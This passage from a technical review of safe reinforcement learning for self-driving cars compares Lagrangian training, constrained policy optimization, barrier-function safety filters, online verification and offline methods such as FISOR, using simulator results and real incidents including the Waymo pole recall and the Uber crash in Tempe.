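Another weakness is that the same penalty rate applies in every state, whether the car is on an empty motorway or outside a school. Some methods train a second neural network to set a separate rate for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* reports that this makes the oscillation worse. When the network raises the rate near a hazard, it tends to raise it in neighbouring safe states as well. Once the policy stops visiting the dangerous states, the network can lose the high rates it had learned for them. The paper's own method adds a quadratic penalty to steady the rates.

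The ordinary method reduces violations, sometimes by a lot, but it can make a policy much less useful without eliminating them. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared policies in the MetaDrive simulator on roads not used in training, counting each collision or lane departure as one violation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm without a constraint, averaged 15.25 violations per drive and reached its destination in 71 per cent of drives. Adding a Lagrange multiplier cut violations to 2.56 per drive and the success rate to 63 per cent. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, a related algorithm, averaged 1.57 violations per drive but reached its destination in only 27 per cent of drives.

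### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method may exceed its budget by any amount during training, and the designer finds out only afterwards. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Their algorithm, CPO, was the first such method to work with neural networks, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

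CPO estimates a new policy's reward and cost before running it, using drives by the old policy. These estimates are reliable only if the two policies behave similarly. At each update, CPO therefore looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget and which stays inside a trust region around the old policy. The trust region is the set of policies whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old one, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, is at most δ.

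If the update solves this problem exactly, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

E[C] ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here E[C] is the discounted cost, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the size of the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state.

The guarantee holds, but it is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess over the budget is 1,400ε. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, the expected cost can never be more than 1. But if the new policy raises the chance of a crash by a tenth of a percentage point in even one state, ε is at least 0.001 and the bound is at least d + 1.4, which is above that maximum. To guarantee an excess of no more than 0.01 when ε is 1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues derive a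 stricter update that would always stay within the budget, but they use the trust region instead because the stricter update's steps would be too small in practice.

The trust region also limits only the average divergence between the old and new policies over the states that the old policy visits. If a child runs into the road in one of every 10,000 steps, a limit of 0.01 on the average allows a divergence of 100 in those steps, which is more than enough to replace braking with accelerating. The trust region therefore does least to protect the policy's behaviour in rare situations, which matter most for a zero-collision requirement.

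Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that CPO's bound also ignores any error in estimating costs from a limited number of drives. This error can be huge when collisions are rare. If the true rate is 1 collision in 10,000 drives, a batch of 1,000 drives will usually contain none, and the policy will then look perfectly safe.

Tangri and Calliess's own method, Canary, limits the probability that a drive's total cost exceeds some value ℓ. It bounds that probability using the cost's average and standard deviation, whatever the shape of the distribution. To keep the probability below 1 per cent, the average has to be about ten standard deviations below ℓ, which is deliberately cautious. For a cost that is either 0 or 1, with ℓ set at 0.5, this allows a collision on only about 0.25 per cent of drives. Canary was the only method to satisfy its constraint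 reliably in all three environments they tested, but they state that no update is guaranteed to satisfy it, and the target probability is still above zero.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, became the standard benchmark for these methods. In its first results, simple Lagrangian algorithms stayed within their constraint limits better than CPO did. None of its tasks resembles road traffic, and driving studies have since moved to simulators with lanes, junctions and other vehicles.

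### Results in driving simulators

In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained policies in the SUMO and CARLA simulators. Their method predicts how nearby vehicles will react and gives each action a risk score from 0 to 1. The predicted chance of a violation has a weight of 90 per cent in the score, and uncertainty has the other 10 per cent. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the average score below 0.5. This limit is generous, since an action with a 55 per cent predicted chance of a violation and no uncertainty would score just under it.

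On a long test route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, SAC collided in 24 per cent of drives, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier in 17 per cent, and the new method in 5 per cent. The paper's discussion gives the new method's rate as below 1 per cent, but the 5 per cent in its table is consistent with the reported success rate of 95 per cent. The method crashed about 284 times in 2,000 training drives on this route, so it is safer to train it in a simulator.

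In these SUMO results, the collision rate was zero only once, during training, when the new method drove straight across a junction in the lighter of two traffic flows. This task was easy, since plain SAC collided in only 1 per cent of drives.

*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies motorway overtaking in the simulator highway-env. Each collision or lane violation has a cost of 5, and risky positions add a continuous cost. The method predicts several possible futures, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds a limit, and combines suggestions from a Lagrangian policy, its own previous plan and a rule-based driver. The paper reports 100 test drives of 20 seconds at each of three traffic densities.

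These are the collision rates from both studies, with those for the intersection in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, where the figures also include other safety violations:

| Study and task | SAC | SAC or similar with a multiplier | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (2025), two junctions with traffic lights, dense traffic | 26% | 21% | 3% |
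| Hu and colleagues (2025), long route | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, intersection | 21.1% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, motorway, light traffic | 11.0% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, motorway, medium traffic | 19.0% | 18.0% | 2.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, motorway, heavy traffic | 42.0% | 37.6% | 8.4% |

A multiplier alone usually helps a little, but in light motorway traffic the policy with one did slightly worse. Some of these differences are well within the variation between training runs. At the intersection, the multiplier also made the car more likely to get stuck. The share of drives that timed out rose from 3.5 to 13.1 per cent, while the share that succeeded barely changed.

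The three methods with large reductions in the last column penalise violations and also check or correct actions while the car is driving. In the motorway study, removing the rule-based driver from the mixture cut the collision-free rate in medium traffic from 97.8 to 85.4 per cent. Much of the safety therefore came from rules rather than training.

That rule-based driver, used alone, had no collisions at any density. It had an advantage because the surrounding vehicles followed the same two models of human driving that it uses, with varied settings. Liu and colleagues do not report its reward, so it may have been slow. On the long SUMO route, a simpler rule-based driver collided in 32 per cent of drives, more than any of the trained policies. Rule-based drivers can evidently avoid all collisions in traffic that matches their assumptions but do badly in other traffic.

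The motorway study recorded no collisions in light traffic, but over only 100 drives of 20 seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. A careful human driver would also expect to drive that long without a crash.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, used more realistic traffic. They replayed real driving scenes from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets in the MetaDrive simulator, with background vehicles that react to the car. They trained on 5,000 scenes from each dataset and tested on another 1,000. A crash or leaving the road incurred a cost of 2. They compared five algorithms, including CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, each with and without an extra network that predicts how soon a violation will occur.

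| Without the extra network | Cost, Waymo scenes | Reached destination | Cost, nuPlan scenes | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 88% | 3.26 | 79% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.03 | 81% | 1.57 | 72% |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 1.15 | 67% | 2.49 | 52% |

The extra network often lowered the cost but sometimes raised it, and no combination averaged less than 1.15 on either collection. Each violation adds 2 to the cost, so even the lowest average means more than one violation for every two scenes. On the Waymo scenes, CPO's cost averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 6.38, which suggests that a minority of scenes contained many violations each. Part of the cost may come from the replay, since the expert that Keswani and Bhattacharyya used as a reference reached its destination in every scene but still averaged 0.16 and 0.07 on the two collections.

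Training at a larger scale can make a collision penalty far more effective than these studies suggest. In 2025 Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive among one another, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The reward penalized collisions, and the training used no human driving data. In simulation the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or about 153,000 hours, between incidents. Soft methods therefore do not inherently produce failure rates of several per cent. But even if the policy did as well on real roads, a fleet of 100,000 cars each driving five hours a day would still have about three incidents a day.

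### The utility pole in Phoenix

Weighting collisions by severity is sensible, because a car that braked as hard for a plastic bag as for a person would cause crashes. But the weights work only if the software correctly identifies what the car is about to hit.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt, but the car had some damage. Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its vehicles that could drive without a person on board. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) confirms that the system could hit a pole if its perception software had given the pole a "low damage score". According to The Robot Report, Waymo said the low score was an error that the software update corrected.

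The score was only one of four conditions that had to hold at the same time. The pole also had to be within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. It had to be in the car's intended path, and there could be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

Waymo has not explained how the score affects the choice of path, and the recall report does not mention reinforcement learning, but a low score could cause such a crash. Suppose a convenient place to pull over is worth 0.5 points, hitting a pole carries a penalty of 100 points and hitting a bag a penalty of 0.1. If the software scores the pole like a bag, pulling over there gains a net 0.4 points even if the car is certain to hit the pole, so the car would do it. Raising every penalty fourfold would not change that choice. In the tractor example, the software used the right penalty for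 a crash and accepted a small chance of one, whereas here it would accept a certain crash because the penalty was too low.

Waymo updated its software to respond better to poles and added a hard road edge to its map between such objects and the drivable surface. If the car treats that edge as a boundary it may not cross, it will avoid the pole even when the damage score is wrong, provided the pole is where the map shows it.

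Many obstacles, such as chains, gates and similar barriers, may block the way one day and be open the next. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury, and attributes them to how the system detected the objects or responded to them. The remedy this time was new software alone, which Waymo says "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

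## Enforcing a hard constraint while the car drives

A trained policy can still propose an action that causes a collision, however heavily training penalises collisions. While the car is driving, a safety filter checks each action the planner proposes before it reaches the brakes and steering. If the action keeps the car in the feasible region, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, usually the one closest to the proposal.

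The planner can then be almost anything, because the guarantee depends only on the filter and its assumptions. *SanDRA* (2025) applies such a check to the driving decisions of a large language model.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state a safety margin, m, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

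rate of change of m ≥ −αm

The designer chooses the positive number α. If α is 1 per second, a 10-metre margin may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a 1-metre margin by at most 1 metre per second. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so a car that starts inside the safe set stays there.

At each step, the filter looks for the acceleration a that is closest to the planner's proposal p:

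minimise (a − p)², subject to the condition on m and the limits of the brakes and engine

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly.

The distance to an obstacle doesn't work as the margin. It shrinks at the car's current speed, which braking can't change instantly, so the condition would not depend on a at all. The margin has to take speed into account, as the value V did for the car and the wall. With speed v, distance d and maximum braking b, reversing the sign of V gives the distance left over after a full stop:

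m = d − v²/(2b)

Its rate of change is −v − va/b, where a is negative during braking. Putting this into the condition gives

a ≤ b(αm/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and is 20 metres from the wall, b is 8 m/s² and α is 1. The car needs 12.25 metres to stop, so the margin is 7.75 metres. The filter allows an acceleration of at most 8 × (7.75/14 − 1), or about −3.6 m/s². If the planner outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 3.6 m/s² instead.

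A tenth of a second later, the margin is 6.98 metres. The planner's proposal would have cut it to 6.17 metres. The condition required at least 7.01 metres, and the car is 3 centimetres short because the filter held the braking constant for that tenth of a second. A real filter needs a small allowance for this shortfall.

A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 1, the filter starts to slow a car travelling at a steady 14 m/s when the wall is about 26 metres away. With α = 5, it starts at 15 metres, which interferes less with the planner but requires harder braking.

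With a single wall, full braking satisfies the condition whenever the margin is zero or more, so there is always an action the filter can allow. In traffic, the conditions for several road users may conflict, leaving no action that satisfies them all. Kushwaha and Biron list this as an open problem for hard barrier filters, along with deadlock. In a deadlock, a car can get stuck behind a parked lorry, for example, if the safe action closest to driving on is always to stand still.

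Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *Brain-SAD* that many filters apply the same boundary, estimated from recorded driving, whether a neighbouring car is going straight or about to turn. Their controller tightens or loosens the boundary according to the risk it predicts from nearby vehicles. This may suit traffic better, but any guarantee then depends on those predictions.

### Verifying a fail-safe plan

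Online verification checks whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a version that they developed in Munich and tested on a BMW. It repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
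2. A prediction program computes every position that the others could legally reach at each moment.
3. The verifier finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car could still brake or swerve clear of all those positions.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.
5. If it finds one, the car follows the new trajectory. If not, the car continues with the last verified trajectory, including its fail-safe ending.

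The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If it has a verified plan in one cycle, then in the next it either has a new verified plan or keeps the old one. The old plan is still safe because the prediction covered everything other road users could legally do until the plan's end.

A car can often start a swerve later than a stop and still avoid a collision. In their track tests, Pek and Althoff allowed braking of up to 4 m/s², sideways acceleration of up to 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With these values, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop. Moving into a free lane 3.5 metres to the side takes 1.24 seconds, or about 17 metres, so the planner can stay in control for another 11 metres.

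Their following distance is also correct when the car behind brakes much harder than the car in front, where the formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is wrong.

Gentle fail-safe braking is more comfortable, but it makes the verifier reject more plans. As *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains, a longer stop requires predicting further ahead, and the areas that other road users might occupy grow with time. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds at 8 m/s² and 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s². Doubling the time roughly quadruples the uncertainty in another car's position due to its unknown acceleration. The paper used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

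The prediction covers only legal behaviour, so the car is guaranteed not to cause a collision as long as everyone else obeys the rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this "legal safety". The prediction can adapt to an individual who breaks a rule. Pek and Althoff say that if a crash still happens, the developer can show that somebody else broke the law.

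### Tests on a track and on recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments on a closed track at up to 54 km/h, with simulated moving vehicles and pedestrians. For some runs they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one run the planner drove the test car, a BMW, at a foam car without reacting, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped the BMW just short. In another, a simulated car cut in 45 metres ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

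*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) covers more complicated traffic, using three scenes recorded in and around Munich. In the first, the car wanted to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds the verifier could not rule out a collision inside the junction, so the fail-safe plan kept the car out of it. Once a cyclist had passed, the car completed the turn ahead of the oncoming traffic. In the second, a lane change in dense traffic, the car always had a plan for returning safely and never needed to use a fail-safe manoeuvre.

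In the third scene, a man looking at his phone walked into the road. The legal rules assume that pedestrians do not cross in front of passing cars, so Pek removed that rule for this man before he stepped out, and the car slowed down in time. Pek suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to remove such rules. The guarantee would then depend on that program correctly predicting who is about to break the law.

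Pek also tried a planner that ignored all other traffic. The verifier still kept the car safe in the junction and pedestrian scenes, though the car had to brake at up to 6 m/s² at the junction.

To find out how often the method would interfere with ordinary driving, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route in March 2019. Afterwards they ran the verifier on the driver's inputs. On the trip with the most interventions, it approved 6,056 of 6,157 checks, or 98.4 per cent. They examined the other 101 by hand, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

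| Reason for intervening | Checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | Unjustified |
| Numerical failure in the solver | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead leaving the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

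Most of the unjustified interventions have causes that better software could fix. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice this, which seems optimistic, because at the route's average speed it means braking at about 2 m/s² for no visible reason.

These results are encouraging, but the verifier never controlled a car in real traffic. The recordings show how often it would have intervened, but not how the people in them would have reacted.

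### When no safe action exists

If the car in the braking example is 10 metres from the wall and still doing 14 m/s, the margin is −2.25 metres and the condition requires braking at 9.3 m/s² or more. The brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s², so the optimisation problem has no solution.

Engineers usually deal with this by adding a slack variable, ε, which lets the filter break the condition at a price ρ:

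minimise (a − p)² + ρε, subject to rate of change of m ≥ −αm − ε and ε ≥ 0

This problem always has a solution, but the filter brakes fully only if the penalty weight is high enough. If the planner still wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the weight is 4, the filter brakes at only 2.5 m/s², and the car would hit the wall at about 43 km/h. Any weight above about 10.3 produces full braking, which reduces the impact speed to 22 km/h.

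A low penalty weight also causes violations that the filter could have avoided. At 20 metres from the wall, a weight of 4 again gives braking of 2.5 m/s², although the hard filter would brake at 3.6 m/s². Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid this by using a known result that the soft and hard versions give the same answer if the weight is higher than the hard problem's largest Lagrange multiplier and the hard problem has a solution. In this example the multiplier is about 5.2. Calculating it at every step takes time, so they chose a large weight of 1,000 instead.

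If the penalty for violating the constraint is high enough, the constraint stays hard as long as a safe action exists and becomes soft when none does, which is when a collision is most likely. The paper's experiment shows that this is still better than a filter that returns no solution.

They simulated three agents that had to reach targets on a flat surface without hitting one another. A small neural network estimated how each action would affect the distances one step later. Under normal conditions, neither the hard filter nor the one with slack allowed any collisions. The researchers then made the task harder, either by starting the agents in unsafe positions or by disturbing their movements at random. These are the average numbers of collisions over ten runs:

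| | No filter | Hard filter | Filter with slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, unsafe starts | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Training, disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Testing, unsafe starts | 1,387 | 137 | 53 |
| Testing, disturbances | 1,500 | 678 | 41 |

The hard problem became infeasible in 20.9 per cent of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7 per cent of those with disturbances. When that happened, the filter could not correct the agents' actions. The slack version still corrected them as far as possible, although with unsafe starts it earned less reward than the hard version.

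The study provides good evidence for using slack rather than a hard filter with no backup. It provides little evidence about a hard filter with a stored fail-safe plan, which it did not test. Pek and Althoff's planner also uses slack variables, but only to let the car brake harder than is comfortable. The limits on position and maximum braking stay hard, and if the planner finds no solution, the car carries out its stored plan.

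Slack is also common in model predictive control, in which a car plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. To save time, the controller often searches only near its previous plan, so it can miss a much better one, such as changing lanes instead of braking. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) uses a trained policy to suggest a different starting point, which the controller then refines under collision constraints with slack.

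They tested it on 1,000 simulated motorway drives at each of two traffic densities. In light traffic, 62.5 per cent of drives with the ordinary controller ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 30.8 per cent for the policy alone and 21.5 per cent for the combination. In dense traffic the figures were 78.8, 54.0 and 35.3 per cent. The study does not separate the effect of the slack from that of the controller's other approximations, but a car can evidently still crash when its controller's equations include a collision constraint.

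### What the guarantee assumes

A proof about a filter applies only while the car and its surroundings match the filter's model. For a car in traffic, it depends on at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors correctly detect everything relevant | The software misses, misplaces or misidentifies an object | An object appears at close range, jumps or changes type, or there is no sign before impact |
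| The tyres have enough grip | Rain, ice or worn tyres | The wheels slip, or the car turns or slows less than it should |
| The brakes respond on time and with full force | A delay, overheating or a fault | The measured braking lags behind the command or falls short of it |
| Other road users stay within the assumed limits | Somebody brakes harder, drives faster or crosses illegally | A road user turns up outside the predicted area |

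The failure may become apparent too late to prevent a crash. In the first braking example, the car is 20 metres from the wall and the filter calculates a margin of 7.75 metres. If the road is wet and allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 24.5 metres to stop, so a crash is already certain. The filter first commands 3.6 m/s², which the wet road can provide. Nothing seems wrong until it commands more than 4 m/s² a moment later.

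Designers can protect against this by assuming weak brakes. Pek and Althoff's limit of 4 m/s² left some margin for bad weather, and their test days included heavy rain.

Position uncertainty is harder to cover. Pek's software represents each measurement as an interval based on its estimated standard deviation. If the interval extends one standard deviation either way and the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies outside it about a third of the time. Wider intervals would cover more errors but leave the car less free road.

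In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) note that most verification methods assume dynamics that are known or deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result). They train a model of how the system responds, measure its errors on separate data, and use those errors to set the intervals. They consider perfect safety impractical in this setting and aim for a chosen high probability of staying safe. This only limits the chance of any violation, so the constraint is soft again.

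### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the NTSB report, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 40 mph, a car covers about 100 metres in that time, five times the distance it needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

The sensors had detected her, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time the classification changed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

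A verifier that considered only legal behaviour might also have failed here. Signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. To predict that she might cross, the software would have had to recognise her as a pedestrian and allow for her breaking the rule.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and to rely on the operator to take over. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

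The system did not attempt emergency braking because no available action could avoid the collision. The hard filter in the three-agent study similarly stopped correcting actions when its problem had no solution. The car was roughly 21 metres from her, travelling at about 40 mph. Braking at 8 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph if it began after 0.2 seconds, or about 25 mph if it began after half a second. These are rough estimates, but either speed would have given her a much better chance of surviving.

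Uber later changed the software and, according to Fortune (2019), told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 40 mph that leaves about 70 metres, enough to stop by braking at just over 2 m/s².

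## Learning a policy that aims at zero violations

A safety filter usually needs a model of how the car responds to its brakes and steering. Reinforcement learning can work without one because the policy learns from experience, but the usual training methods tend to leave some violations even when the cost budget is zero. To remove these, researchers have looked for training signals that identify danger before a violation happens.

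### An energy function in place of a cost

The usual cost stays at zero until something has already gone wrong. As Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a policy that has stopped breaking the constraint no longer receives any cost, so it loses its knowledge of which actions are dangerous. Their method, the safe set actor-critic, uses an energy function φ, which rises as danger approaches. For one obstacle it is

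φ(s) = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ + kv

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and v is the speed at which the gap is closing. The designer chooses the positive numbers σ, n and k. At each step, the policy must pick an action that leads to a state s′ with

φ(s′) ≤ max(φ(s) − η, 0)

If the energy is zero or less, it must stay there. If it is above zero, it must fall by at least η per step until it reaches zero.

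Suppose n is 1, σ is negligible, d_min is 2 metres and k is 4 seconds. For a car approaching a parked van at 12 m/s (43 km/h), the energy reaches zero at 50 metres. To stop it rising further, the car must brake at v/k, or 3 m/s². With k at 1 second, the energy would reach zero at only 14 metres and the car would have to brake at 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The method therefore works only if the designer picks a function for which a suitable action always exists. Such a function can make the car brake much earlier than necessary. With k at 4 seconds, the car must start slowing down at 50 metres, although braking at a constant 3 m/s² would stop it in 24 metres.

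The condition resembles that of a control barrier function, but a barrier filter needs a model to compute φ(s′). Ma and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict, from the current state and action, how far the next step will exceed the limit. Another network sets a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. The policy maximises reward minus the multiplier times the predicted excess. They prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy, but they assume, among other things, that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true when other drivers are on the road.

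On four navigation tasks in Safety Gym, the method's policies committed a few violations early in training, then settled at zero. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO continued to commit some violations, although their limit was also zero.

The driving test took place in random traffic at a simulated junction modelled on a real one in eastern China. The car could brake at up to 3 m/s². After training, the researchers ran the policy on a real automated car's computing unit, which they connected to the simulator. In one left turn, the car hurried across and hit an oncoming car under the CPO policy, whereas under the new policy it either passed with a small gap or waited.

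The new policy still had a cost rate of about 0.5 per cent after training. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, in which other vehicles occasionally drove into their car after it had stopped. They may well be right, and these collisions would then be similar to the lorry hitting a car at a red light. But the paper doesn't report how many there were or where the car had stopped, and a car that stops in the middle of a junction may be partly at fault. The abstract's claim that the policy reached zero violations in every environment is true only if this explanation is correct.

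### Learning the feasible region from recordings

The safe set actor-critic still depends on a hand-designed energy function, and its policy violates safety constraints while it learns. FISOR (Zheng et al., 2024) avoids both problems by learning the feasible region from recorded drives, some of which must be unsafe, and never acting in the environment during training.

It uses the discounted update from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to learn V(s), the smallest worst-case violation that any policy can achieve from state s. Q(s, a) is the smallest worst-case violation achievable after the car takes action a in state s. In principle, V(s) is the lowest Q(s, a) over all possible actions, but the recordings contain only some of those actions, and a network's estimate of Q for the others can be far too optimistic.

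FISOR therefore considers only recorded actions and fits V with a lopsided error. If a recorded action is safer than the current estimate of V, its squared error counts nine times as much as that of a more dangerous action. This pulls the estimate towards the safest recorded actions. Suppose half the recorded drivers in some state braked safely, with a value of −1, and half carried on and crashed, with a value of 25. The plain average would be 12, but the lopsided fit gives 1.6.

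That is still above zero, so FISOR would be too cautious and treat the state as infeasible even though half the drivers got out of it safely. In this example, the state would count as feasible only if about 74 per cent of them braked. The learned region therefore depends on how the recorded drivers usually behaved as well as on what the car could do.

The values −1 and 25 come from the experiments. The benchmark's recordings give a cost for each step but no safety function h, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 in every safe state and 25 in every unsafe one. Without discounting, only the sign would matter. With their discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen n steps from now gives

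V = −1 + 26 × 0.99ⁿ

which stays above zero for up to 324 steps. If unsafe states had an h of 1, the same certain violation would look safe from 69 steps away. They chose 25 because the method worked best when the average predicted value was near zero.

This choice also removes any measure of severity. A scraped bumper and a high-speed crash both have an h of 25, so when a collision is unavoidable, FISOR can rank actions only by how long they delay it.

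### Different goals inside and outside the region

Once FISOR has learned V and Q, it trains the policy by weighted imitation. The policy copies the recorded actions, but it copies some much more strongly than others:

| State | Recorded action | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, V ≤ 0 | Keeps the car in the feasible region, Q ≤ 0 | exp(3 × extra reward) |
| Feasible, V ≤ 0 | Leaves the feasible region, Q > 0 | 0 |
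| Infeasible, V > 0 | Any | exp(−5 × (Q − V)) |

"Extra reward" is the total reward expected from an action minus the estimate for that state. Suppose the car is behind a cyclist, in a feasible state, and the recordings include drivers who passed closely, passed wide and waited. The close pass has a positive Q, so it gets no weight. If the extra reward is 0.5 for the wide pass and -0.2 for waiting, their weights are 4.5 and 0.55, so the policy imitates the wide pass about eight times as strongly as waiting.

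The table contains no weight for trading reward against safety. Inside the feasible region, safety determines which actions are allowed and reward ranks them. Outside it, reward has no effect. Unlike a Lagrangian method, FISOR can learn the safety estimates V and Q, the reward estimates, and the policy one after another, so an error in the policy cannot feed back into the safety estimates.

The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action in several small steps. It can represent swerving left and swerving right as separate options without averaging them into driving straight on. During driving, the policy proposes 16 actions, and the car takes the one with the lowest Q.

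Zheng and colleagues tested each part of their method by removing it. In one version they replaced the worst-violation value with the expected total cost, which a network rarely estimates as exactly zero even in safe states. In a simple navigation problem, this version classed far too many states as infeasible, even with a tolerance of 0.001. It earned less reward on all eight simulated robot tasks, averaging −0.03 against 0.39 for the full method. It was also less safe despite its misplaced caution, with an average cost of 1.12 times the limit instead of 0.10.

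On six tasks with a car-like robot, removing the training for infeasible states raised the average cost from 0.53 to 4.1 times the limit. This suggests that the robots often entered states the method classified as infeasible, and that learning to leave them was very important. Replacing the diffusion model with a simpler policy raised the cost to 2.3 times the limit. These ablations did not use road traffic.

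### Results on simulated roads

The driving part of the benchmark has nine tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and three densities of traffic. Zheng and colleagues trained each method three times per task from different random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 20 drives. That makes 60 drives per task, far too few to show that collisions are rare. Reward is on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded drive and 1 is the best. Normalised cost is the average total cost per drive divided by the limit of 5. These are averages over the nine tasks:

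| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all recorded drives | 0.40 | 3.21 | 16 |
| BCQ-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier | 0.59 | 7.48 | 37 |
| CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | −0.06 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

FISOR's safety cost was 92 per cent lower than plain imitation's, and it earned nearly as much reward. CPQ's cost was slightly lower still, but it earned less reward than the worst recorded drive, so it was a very poor driving policy. BCQ-Lag made the most progress of the four, but its cost was more than seven times its limit.

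Under the benchmark, a method is safe if its normalised cost is no higher than 1, which is a soft limit on average cost. FISOR met this limit in all 26 tasks, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as the only method to guarantee safety in all of them. However, FISOR is designed for a hard constraint of zero cost, and it still averaged 1.25 units of cost per drive.

It is unclear how many collisions this represents, because the paper states only that an unsafe step has a cost above zero. Other studies with the same simulator assign different costs, such as the 2 that Keswani and Bhattacharyya used for a crash or for leaving the road. FISOR averaged five violations in every four drives if each has a cost of 1, or five in every eight if each has a cost of 2. Either rate would be intolerable on a public road, though some violations may have involved leaving the road without a collision.

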